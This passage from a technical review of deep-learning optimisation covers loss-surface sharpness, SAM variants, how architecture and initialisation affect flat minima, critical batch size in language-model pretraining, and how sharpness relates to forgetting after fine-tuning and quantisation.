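Chen and Zhou's correction, XSAM, searches explicitly for the worst direction. It takes the plane containing the direction to the uphill point and the gradient at that point, measures the loss in several directions within the plane, and moves the weights away from the direction with the highest loss. That direction's angle within the plane changes slowly during training, so XSAM updates it only occasionally. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs took 2.43 hours with XSAM and 2.40 with SAM. Chen and Zhou report consistently better results with XSAM. But XSAM approximates the worst-case loss more closely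 than SAM does, which won't by itself close the gap in large-batch accuracy if the trace matters more.

### Effects on what the network learns

SAM can also change which features of the data a network uses. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studies networks that multiply each input feature by two trained weights and add up the results. It analyses training with the logistic loss in infinitesimal steps.

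The effect is easiest to see in a variant of SAM that moves every weight by the same distance ρ. With one training example and two equal, positive weights w for each feature of size μ, gradient descent makes w grow at a rate proportional to μw, so the largest feature eventually dominates. SAM evaluates the gradient at a point where each weight is smaller by ρ, which changes the rate to μ(w − ρ). Weights that start above ρ therefore grow, while those that start below it shrink to zero. If ρ = 1, a feature of size 2 with starting weights of 0.8 is lost and a feature of size 1 with starting weights of 1.2 dominates, whereas gradient descent from the same start would come to rely on the larger feature.

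Standard SAM, which limits the total length of the perturbation, has a milder form of this bias. If the loss goes to zero, the network ends up relying on the same features as with gradient descent, but it can rely on minor features first. Moon and colleagues attribute the early reliance on minor features to the division by the gradient's length. Real training stops after a finite time, so networks trained with and without SAM may differ in the features they use as well as in their sharpness.

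## Can architecture and initialisation make large batches find flatter minima?

Architecture determines the loss surface, and initialisation determines where on it training starts. Keskar and colleagues asked about both in questions (c) and (d). Good choices of each let large-batch training use higher learning rates, but there is much less evidence that they lead to flatter minima. The exception is linear networks, where suitable starting weights can take even full-batch training to the flattest minima, or close to them.

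### The least sharpness a network can have

Some sharpness is unavoidable. Take a chain of m weights with the loss ½(w₁w₂⋯wₘ − τ)², which extends the two-weight surface. At a minimum the product equals τ, so its derivative with respect to wⱼ is τ/wⱼ, and the Hessian's only non-zero eigenvalue is

λmax = τ² Σ 1/wⱼ²

The flattest minima are again the balanced ones. For the loss above, the formula of Mulayoff and Michaeli gives them a sharpness of

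m · |τ|^(2 − 2/m)

With τ = 1, the flattest minimum has a sharpness of 2 for two weights, 10 for ten and 50 for fifty. Full-batch gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate is at most 2/m. A learning rate that starts at 0.01 and grows with the batch size could therefore increase 20-fold with ten layers, but only 4-fold with fifty.

The same formula holds for linear networks with whole layers of weights if the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In that case τ is the largest factor by which the correct linear map stretches an input. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, drop the assumption about the inputs for networks with one output. Their upper and lower bounds on the minimum sharpness grow roughly linearly with depth and don't depend on width. In their experiments, networks of different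 depths trained successfully only at learning rates below about 2 divided by the minimum sharpness.

Xu and colleagues split the Hessian trace of a trained network into this unavoidable part and an excess that depends on the training method. In their model with two outputs, trained to copy its input, the unavoidable part is 4 per layer, so 8 with two layers and 40 with ten. A deep network can therefore be sharper than a shallow one that computes the same function, even if training has found the deep network's flattest minimum.

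### Depth, skip connections and width

Depth also strengthens progressive sharpening in nonlinear networks. Yoo and colleagues trained fully connected networks of equal width with nearly infinitesimal steps, and sharpness rose more in the deeper ones. In separate experiments, sharpness rose more with larger batches.

Skip connections, also called residual connections, add a layer's input to its output, so the layer only computes a change. Without them, each layer multiplies a signal's size by some factor. Over fifty layers, a factor of 1.1 multiplies the signal by about 117, and a factor of 0.9 multiplies it by about 0.005. Skip connections keep each factor close to 1 as long as the added changes are small.

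The plots by Li and colleagues suggest that skip connections make a large difference in deep networks. With 20 layers, the loss surface looked smooth with or without them. With 56 layers and no skip connections, it looked chaotic and the minimum looked fairly sharp. With skip connections, the low-loss region looked almost the same at 20 and 110 layers. But the deeper networks without skip connections needed an initial learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which raises the cap on sharpness tenfold, so part of the contrast could come from the learning rate.

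Two studies found opposite effects of skip connections on the Hessian. In *PyHessian*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 at several learning rates and analysed the best run for each design. Removing the skip connections raised the Hessian trace slightly at every depth. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) found that removing them from a 32-layer network moved all the eigenvalues closer to zero. Neither comparison adjusted for the size of the weights, which changes curvature in networks with batch normalisation, so the conflict is hard to resolve.

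The effect on test accuracy in the experiments of Yao and colleagues is clearer:

| Network | 20 layers | 32 layers | 38 layers | 56 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.01% | 92.05% | 92.37% | 93.59% |
| Without skip connections | 90.66% | 89.80% | 88.92% | 87.38% |
| Without batch normalisation | 87.27% | 66.57% | 53.65% | did not train |

Evidence on width is mixed. When Li and colleagues increased the number of filters in a 56-layer network up to eightfold, the minima looked flatter and test error fell, but greater width does not consistently weaken progressive sharpening. How the weights are scaled with width can also matter. Caporali and colleagues suspect that their CDP step size made mean-field networks sharper because the top Hessian eigenvalues are closer together in those networks, whereas their theory requires the largest to be well separated from the second.

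### What normalisation layers change

Ghorbani and colleagues found that networks without batch normalisation soon develop a few Hessian eigenvalues far larger than the rest, and that nearly all of the gradient lies in the corresponding directions. This slows training, because the direction of highest curvature limits the learning rate. At the highest stable rate, each step moves the weights only 2% closer to the minimum along a direction with a hundredth of the top curvature. Batch normalisation largely removed these outlying eigenvalues.

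They tested this explanation by normalising with the mean and variance of the whole dataset instead of each batch's. The outlying eigenvalues returned and training became much slower. λmax was about the same in both networks, but its size relative to the other eigenvalues had changed.

This may matter for large-batch training, because the statistics of a very large batch are close to those of the whole dataset. Batch normalisation could then lose some of its benefit, and normalising over sub-batches would preserve it. The experiment is only indirect evidence, though, since it changed the statistics and not the batch size.

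Batch normalisation doesn't always make the minimum flatter. In the 20-layer network of Yao and colleagues, removing it lowered the top Hessian eigenvalue from about 150 to 100, even though accuracy fell by almost five points. In the 32-layer network, removing it raised the Hessian trace from about 2,000 to 10,000. The deeper networks without batch normalisation ended with high training loss, so their sharpness can't be compared with that of a network that has fitted its data.

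### How the initial scale affects the final minimum

On the loss surface ½(ab − 1)², gradient descent with infinitesimal steps preserves a² − b², so the starting weights determine the sharpness of the minimum it reaches. The starting points below differ only in scale.

| Starting weights (a, b) | Final sharpness |
|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 2.0 |
| (2, 1) | 3.6 |
| (4, 2) | 12.2 |
| (6, 3) | 27.1 |

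With a learning rate of 0.1, the cap is 20, so gradient descent from (6, 3) would have to end at a flatter minimum than the one in the table.

Marion and Chizat found the same pattern in deep linear networks trained with gradient descent from random weights. Small starting weights led to minima close to the lowest possible sharpness at every learning rate that worked, while larger ones led to sharper minima, until the final sharpness levelled off at 2/η. They also prove that training with infinitesimal steps from small enough weights ends within a constant factor of the minimum sharpness. This factor depends on how unevenly the inputs vary, but not on depth or width. The proof covers regression with more examples than inputs. It works because the layers end up with nearly equal weights that are almost as small as the task allows.

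Residual networks offer another good starting point. If the weights in every residual layer start at zero, a linear residual network initially copies its input. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that training with infinitesimal steps from there can converge only to one of the flattest minima, if the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and all layers have the same width. For some target maps, the proof also covers small finite steps. Marion and Chizat allow random starting weights in the residual layers and show that training reaches a minimum whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, if the initial loss is not too high.

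These theorems show that the answer to question (d) is yes for linear networks, because full-batch training reaches flat minima there without any noise. However, when there is enough data to determine the linear map, every minimum computes the same function, so the flatter ones are no more accurate.

The starting weights of ordinary networks seem to lose their influence quickly. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) studied GradInit, a method that tunes the starting weights before training. It gave an image network much lower initial curvature, but within a few steps the curvature was nearly the same as in a network trained from standard weights with warm-up and gradient clipping. This is compatible with the linear results. The starting weights can determine the final sharpness if training never reaches the cap,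 but once it does, the learning rate determines the sharpness. Lasting gradient noise can also erase the influence of the starting weights, as in the solvable model of Xu and colleagues.

### Starting curvature and usable learning rates

Initialisation matters more for whether training diverges in its first steps. In a plain ReLU network with m layers and no normalisation, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output's sensitivity to the weights by c^(m − 1). With the squared loss, this multiplies the main part of the curvature by c^(2m − 2). In a ten-layer network, making the weights 1.5 times as large therefore increases that part of the curvature about 1,500-fold. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, the same change divides the curvature by 2.25.

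Gilmer and colleagues measured the consequences in a 28-layer residual network without batch normalisation. From standard starting weights, training at a learning rate of 0.1 diverged within three steps. With weights 1.5 times as large, it diverged at any learning rate above 0.01. MetaInit, which adjusts the starting weights to lower the curvature, made training at 0.1 possible. Warm-up over 1,000 steps from the standard weights did too, and the two methods reached accuracies of 97.1% and 97.2%.

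*Why Do We Need Warm-up?* by Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) offers a reason why warm-up helps. Early in training, curvature is at most a linear function of how far the loss is above its minimum, so the safe learning rate rises as the loss falls.

Low initial curvature doesn't guarantee stability. Some networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained started below the 2/η threshold and still diverged, because their curvature rose sharply in the first steps. Small design changes also had large effects. Moving normalisation and activation ahead of the convolutions in a 50-layer residual network reduced the highest usable learning rate from at least 10 to about 0.5.

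Depth causes similar problems in language models. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, trained Transformers with 8, 16 and 32 layers at a deliberately high learning rate of 0.008. The 8-layer model trained smoothly, but in the two deeper models, the curvature of the rescaled Hessian that governs Adam's stability spiked during warm-up, and training diverged.

Their remedy is to keep half the layers switched off until warm-up ends and then switch them on in four groups. On one web-text dataset, a 16-layer model trained this way reached a perplexity of 25.0. The unmodified model diverged, and the best competing method reached 49.9.

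As Ramasinghe and colleagues describe the method, all the weight matrices in a switched-off layer are zero. Their gradients are then zero too, as they are at (0, 0) on the two-weight surface, so the added layers could never start to learn unless the implementation differs from the description. The model would in effect stay shallow, which would itself explain its stability.

### Comparing designs across batch sizes

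Gilmer and colleagues also tested how curvature affects large-batch training. They trained versions of the 28-layer network with batch sizes from 16 to 4,096, searched for the best learning rate at each size, and counted the steps needed to reach 85% validation accuracy.

| Version | Effect of larger batches on steps needed | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| With batch normalisation | Falls almost in proportion to batch size | Rises almost in proportion to batch size |
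| Without it, starting weights 1.5 times as large | Barely falls | Stays near 0.003 |

In the second version, the best learning rate was almost always the highest at which training did not diverge. High curvature therefore stopped the learning rate from rising with the batch size, and larger batches saved almost no steps. This is good evidence that architecture and initialisation can help a network train faster with large batches.

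It is weaker evidence about flatness. A learning rate of 0.003 allows a sharpness of up to about 670, while a rate of 0.1 allows only 20, so a design that tolerates higher rates should keep training in flatter regions. But the learning rate in these runs fell towards zero by the end, which removed that limit, and the batch-size experiment did not measure final sharpness. Sharpness also does not always rise when the limit does. When Ghorbani and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through training, the largest eigenvalues shrank.

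Few studies seem to vary architecture and batch size together and then measure the sharpness of the final minimum. Li and colleagues compared architectures only at a batch size of 128, and Yoo and colleagues tested depth and batch size separately. A direct test would require training several architectures at several batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each combination, and measuring sharpness in a way that accounts for depth and the size of the weights.

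## What do large batches do in language model training?

The networks in the 2016 experiments went over the same examples many times, until most of the networks fitted the training set almost perfectly. Pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, usually goes through its text only once. Every batch is new to the model, so the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text, which leaves little room for a generalisation gap like the one in 2016. Training also stops while the loss is still falling, before the weights reach a minimum. The usual reason to limit batch size is therefore to avoid wasting computation, because beyond some point a larger batch uses more text per update without improving each update in proportion.

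### Critical batch size

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) defines the critical batch size as the largest batch size that, with a suitable learning rate, gives about the same loss as smaller ones for the same number of tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) defines it by the number of steps needed to reach a fixed loss. Doubling the batch size roughly halves that number below the critical size, but reduces it much less above it.

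The idea comes from McCandlish and colleagues (2018), who used a quadratic approximation. Let H be the Hessian, S the covariance of single-example gradients and tr the trace. A step with learning rate η and batch size B then changes the loss on average by

−η‖∇L‖² + ½η²[∇LᵀH∇L + tr(SH)/B]

With the best η, the step makes 1/(1 + N/B) of the progress that an exact gradient would make, where

N = tr(SH)/(∇LᵀH∇L)

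A batch of size N/10 makes 9% of the maximum progress, a batch of size N makes 50%, and a batch of size 10N makes 91%. Going from N to 10N therefore uses ten times the computation per step to make 1.8 times the progress.

Since computing H takes a lot of computation, engineers often use the simple noise scale, tr(S)/‖∇L‖², which equals N only if the loss curves equally in all directions. Merrill and colleagues compared this estimate with a direct measurement of the critical batch size on two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights. They took checkpoints from each run and trained them for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, multiplying the learning rate by √k when they multiplied the batch size by k. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller size. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly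 and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, in both models. The simple noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude.

The critical size depends mainly on the amount of training text. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues fitted the law

critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

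with both quantities in tokens. Ten times as much text roughly triples the critical size. For 10.4 billion tokens, the law gives about 1.2 million. In a run of that length, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best loss varied by only 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by 0.004 when the range included 2 million. It classes all these sizes as below critical, so the exact value depends on how much extra loss one accepts.

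Batches larger than the critical size can waste much of the computation. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained a small language model on 470 million tokens, for which the law gives a critical size of about 270,000 tokens. With batches of 2 million, the model reached a loss that batches of 256,000 would have reached with 29% of the computation. The larger batch was eight times the size but only reduced the number of sequential steps from about 510 to 224. Dang and colleagues set the large-batch learning rate and weight decay by a rule instead of tuning them again, so they may have overstated the waste.

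### Increasing the batch size during training

If the critical batch size starts near zero and then grows, the batch size can grow with it. Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size twice while training the 1-billion-weight model, raising the learning rate by a factor of √2 each time. Using 43% fewer updates, the model reached a slightly better loss than in the original run.

In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) give a different reason to increase the batch size. They found that gradient noise grows as the weights move away from their starting values. Their schedule estimates this growth from how far the weights have moved and doubles the batch size when needed to keep the noise from exceeding its initial level. The table gives validation loss after one pass over 2, 12 and 20 billion tokens respectively, with fixed batch sizes measured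 in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Model size (weights) | Small fixed batch | Large fixed batch | Growing batch | Updates, relative to small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.461 (32) | 3.514 (512) | 3.435 | 8.8% |
| 600 million | 2.919 (32) | 2.871 (512) | 2.848 | 8.1% |
| 1 billion | 2.685 (64) | 2.670 (2,048) | 2.633 | 5.3% |

The growing batch gave the lowest loss at every model size. It cut training time by 40%, 28% and 20%, much less than it cut the number of updates. Fazla and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for the small batch, so the growing batch's advantage over the small batch is more convincing than its advantage over the large one. Both baselines used a fixed batch size, so the results support increasing the batch size during training, but they don't show that this rule is better than a simpler schedule.

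For the two larger models, the large fixed batch also beat the small one. Less noise can therefore help in one-pass training, even with far fewer updates.

### Where the extra loss comes from

Dang and colleagues investigated which directions in weight space account for the loss added by a larger batch. They trained a language model on 1.7 billion tokens with batches of 128,000. The optimiser was Muon, which adjusts each matrix of weights so that the update is about equally strong in all the matrix's main directions. At every thousandth step, they branched off new runs that covered the next 134 million tokens, or 8% of training. Each branch worked as follows:

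1. Find the sharpest directions among the roughly 85 million available, using an approximate Hessian adjusted for Muon's rescaling of the gradient.
2. Compute a small-batch update from each batch of 128,000 tokens.
3. After every 16 batches, also compute a large-batch update from their average gradient, with four times the learning rate. This imitates a batch of 2 million tokens.
4. Apply the small-batch updates in the chosen sharp directions and the large-batch updates in all the others.

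The table shows how much higher the validation loss was than in a run that kept the small batch everywhere, in thousandths of a nat (the unit of the loss).

| Branch starts at step | Large batch in all directions | Small batch in the sharpest 16 | Small batch in the sharpest 768 | Small batch in 768 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.7 | 58.9 | 41.6 | 70.4 |
| 3,000 | 36.1 | 34.3 | 18.3 | 36.0 |
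| 5,000 | 28.8 | 21.2 | 11.7 | 28.6 |
| 7,000 | 25.4 | 20.8 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| 9,000 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 16.6 |
| 11,000 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.1 | 14.3 |
| 12,000 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 |

Up to step 9,000, keeping small-batch updates in the sharpest 768 directions, about 0.001% of the total, removed 35% to 59.5% of the penalty. Doing the same in random directions made almost no difference. Individual figures are noisy (one branch gave penalties of 13.5 and 18.9 when repeated), but the pattern holds across starting points.

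From step 11,000 on, the large batch still raised the loss by 0.013 to 0.014 nats, but small-batch updates in the sharp directions no longer reduced this increase. By step 11,000 the learning rate had fallen to about a fifth of its peak, and it reached zero by step 13,000.

Dang and colleagues explain the earlier pattern with a simplified optimiser that moves each weight by the learning rate η in the direction given by the sign of its averaged gradient. If noise dominates, a larger batch size B makes the sign more reliable, and the average movement per step grows as η√B. Keeping the movement per token constant then requires η to grow as √B. If the signal dominates, the sign is already correct, so a larger batch doesn't increase the movement per step, and η must grow in proportion to B. Multiplying the learning rate by four for a batch 16 times as large would suit noisy directions, but cut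 progress per token to a quarter in directions with a clear signal. Steep directions tend to have a clearer signal if their noise is no greater.

The experiment shows where much of the penalty arises but does not confirm that slow movement causes it. The large-batch updates are also bigger, so they could instead be overshooting in steep directions.

The size of the penalty also depends on the optimiser. With separate tuning at each batch size, the SOAP optimiser gave the lowest loss for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million its loss was 0.021 nats higher than that of another optimiser, Shampoo. Both rescale the gradient using statistics gathered for each weight matrix.

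### Training repeatedly on the same text

When text is scarce, a model has to train on it more than once, which makes overfitting possible again. Min trained models on a pool of 1 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size.

| Model size (weights) | Best validation loss, 64 sequences | Best validation loss, 512 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.332 | 3.416 |
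| 474 million | 3.093 | 3.136 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.977 | 3.124 |

With 4,096 tokens per sequence, 64 sequences make a batch of about 262,000 tokens. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final model. For the amount of computation used to train the 1.5-billion-weight model, two laws fitted to one-pass training predict optimal batches 2.9 and 4.7 times as large as Min's. Loss was also higher with batches smaller than 64 sequences, so training did worse with either the most or the least noise.

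The training curves of the largest model help separate optimisation from generalisation. Early on, the batch of 512 had a higher training loss than the batch of 64 because it made fewer updates per pass, which is an optimisation problem. Later its training loss fell below that of the smaller batch, but its validation loss stayed higher and eventually rose. Slow optimisation can't explain this later gap in validation loss. A batch of 16 also ended with a lower training loss and a higher validation loss than a batch of 64, which Min attributes to overfitting from the extra updates.

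Changes to the training recipe give a rough idea of how much each cause contributes, though the curves do not give exact shares. Min cut the documents into new sequences on every pass, used the same weights for the input and output vocabularies, and applied weight decay to those shared weights. The largest model's loss then fell to 2.946 with batches of 64 and to 3.030 with batches of 512. The gap between the two batch sizes shrank from 0.147 to 0.084, so better regularisation removed about 43% of it. The rest could come from either cause.

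Min suggests that noise from small batches acts as a regulariser, but does not measure sharpness. Attempts to recover this regularisation at large batch sizes, by adding artificial gradient noise or using local SGD, gave no clear or consistent improvement.

### Adam's memory

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep running averages of roughly the last 1/(1 − β₁) gradients and the last 1/(1 − β₂) squared gradients. With the common defaults of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, these averages cover about 10 and 1,000 steps. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) shows that the effect of β₂ on sharpness can reverse with batch size.

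They replace Adam with an approximately equivalent method that has no memory but follows a corrected gradient. With the full batch, the correction acts like a penalty on ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute slopes, with a strength proportional to

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

If every weight moves by at most a small distance ρ, the loss can rise by at most about ρ‖∇L‖₁. The norm ‖∇L‖₁ therefore measures sharpness, similar to the box measure φ from 2016. With the defaults, the expression is 9 − 999 = −990. This negative penalty rewards sharpness, so full-batch Adam is drawn towards sharper regions. With β₂ = 0.95 the expression is only −10, and with β₂ = β₁ it is zero.

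Gradient noise adds a term that opposes this reward and grows with the ratio of the simple noise scale to the batch size. For β₁ = 0.9, the balance changes at a batch size of about twice the noise scale. Raising β₂ favours flatter regions when batches are much smaller than this and sharper regions when they are much larger. The derivation leaves out higher-order noise terms and assumes the same noise-to-signal ratio for all weights, so Cattaneo and Shigida trust the direction of the effect more than the exact threshold.

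They tested this in two settings:

- A small Transformer trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, until it overfitted. With small batches, a higher β₂ mostly lowered the best validation perplexity. The effect gradually reversed as the batch grew.
- A model with 280 million weights and the Llama 3 design trained once on about 25 billion tokens, with one small and one large batch size. Validation loss and sharpness both showed the same reversal.

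Cattaneo and Shigida describe the noise scale as closely related to the critical batch size, but Merrill and colleagues found that the two differ by orders of magnitude. A batch could therefore be large enough for a high β₂ to increase sharpness, yet well below the size at which it starts to waste computation.

### Are large-batch language models sharper?

No one seems to have shown that larger batches by themselves lead to sharper models in realistic pretraining. Cattaneo and Shigida compared values of β₂ within each batch size, and Dang and colleagues used curvature to choose directions but did not compare the final sharpness of their models. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) comes closer, because it varies the batch size for GPT-2 medium and measures curvature. However, it trains the model for 8,000 steps on a fixed set of 64 sequences, which is very different from one pass over billions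 of tokens.

The evidence on the learning rate is better. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) estimate sharpness by finding the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which the next step would raise the loss. Computing their measure, 2/η_c, usually takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies in each eigenvector's direction, so it can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, λmax.

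One study found progressive sharpening in saved versions of OLMo-2 with up to 7 billion weights. In smaller Transformers trained with AdamW, it also measured the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian, which governs Adam's stability. This eigenvalue fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed near the stability threshold while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed. The study varied the batch size only in small image networks.

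The effect of batch size on sharpness may depend on how engineers adjust the learning rate. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* found that the best learning rate grew with batch size B as B^0.56, which would lower the full-batch stability cap on sharpness. But the best common rule that Dang and colleagues found for Muon kept the learning rate fixed and raised weight decay instead. At a fixed learning rate, the stability theorems for SGD allow more sharpness with larger batches, though they don't cover Muon.

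The compute needed to measure sharpness is no longer a good reason to leave the question open. Besides using Kalra and colleagues' measure, researchers can estimate sharpness with little compute by perturbing the weights. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that this estimate closely followed the true λmax throughout the pretraining of a model with 14 million weights.

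### Sharpness and forgetting

Sharpness may matter more after pretraining than during it. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on a narrower dataset, and often quantise it (round its weights to fewer bits). Both change the weights, which can damage what the model has learned. In the quadratic approximation, moving the weights by Δ from a point where the gradient is small raises the pretraining loss by about ½‖Δ‖² times the curvature in that direction.

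The rescaling objection is weaker here because the changes act directly on the weights. On the two-weight surface, for instance, raising b by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 at (1, 1) but by 1 at (10, 0.1).

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to make pretrained models flatter: SAM, a higher peak learning rate, and a shorter period of learning-rate decay. They pretrained models with 20 to 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on five datasets. They measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning, and compared models that had learned the new data equally well.

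All three methods reduced forgetting, although they did not always improve the model before fine-tuning. When a model with 60 million weights was pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning it on computer code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 if it had been pretrained with AdamW and 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM. Before fine-tuning, SAM's loss was similar to AdamW's or worse. A learning-rate decay period of 20% of training gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but the shortest period tested, 5%, gave the least forgetting. Peak learning rates above the best value for pretraining also reduced forgetting.

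The methods also made the models easier to quantise. After pretraining on 24 billion tokens, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM. In the longest runs, SAM reduced the damage from quantisation by a factor of two to three. Even the highest learning rate tested, which was ten times the best value for pretraining loss, reduced this damage.

Watts and colleagues checked whether models trained with SAM forgot less only because they had learned less, since less training can also make a model more robust. The SAM models still forgot less when compared with other models at equal pretraining loss. Curvature in the direction of fine-tuning was lower after training with SAM or with higher learning rates, as it should be if the explanation is right. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, so it works better as a rough upper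 limit than as a prediction.

In a larger test, an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens was trained on 50 billion more with either SAM or the standard recipe. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, 42.9 against 43.2. It lost less of its benchmark score after fine-tuning, as the table shows.

| Change to the model | Reduction in lost score with SAM |
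|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (following instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | no improvement |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 40% |

Watts and colleagues do not know why MusicPile was an exception, when it was among the datasets with the largest gains in the smaller models. They trained with small batches, so their results show a benefit from flatness but not whether large batches make forgetting worse. Staying close to the pretrained model is not always best. Kalra and colleagues found that leaving the pretrained region during fine-tuning improved scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while staying in it gave better scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.
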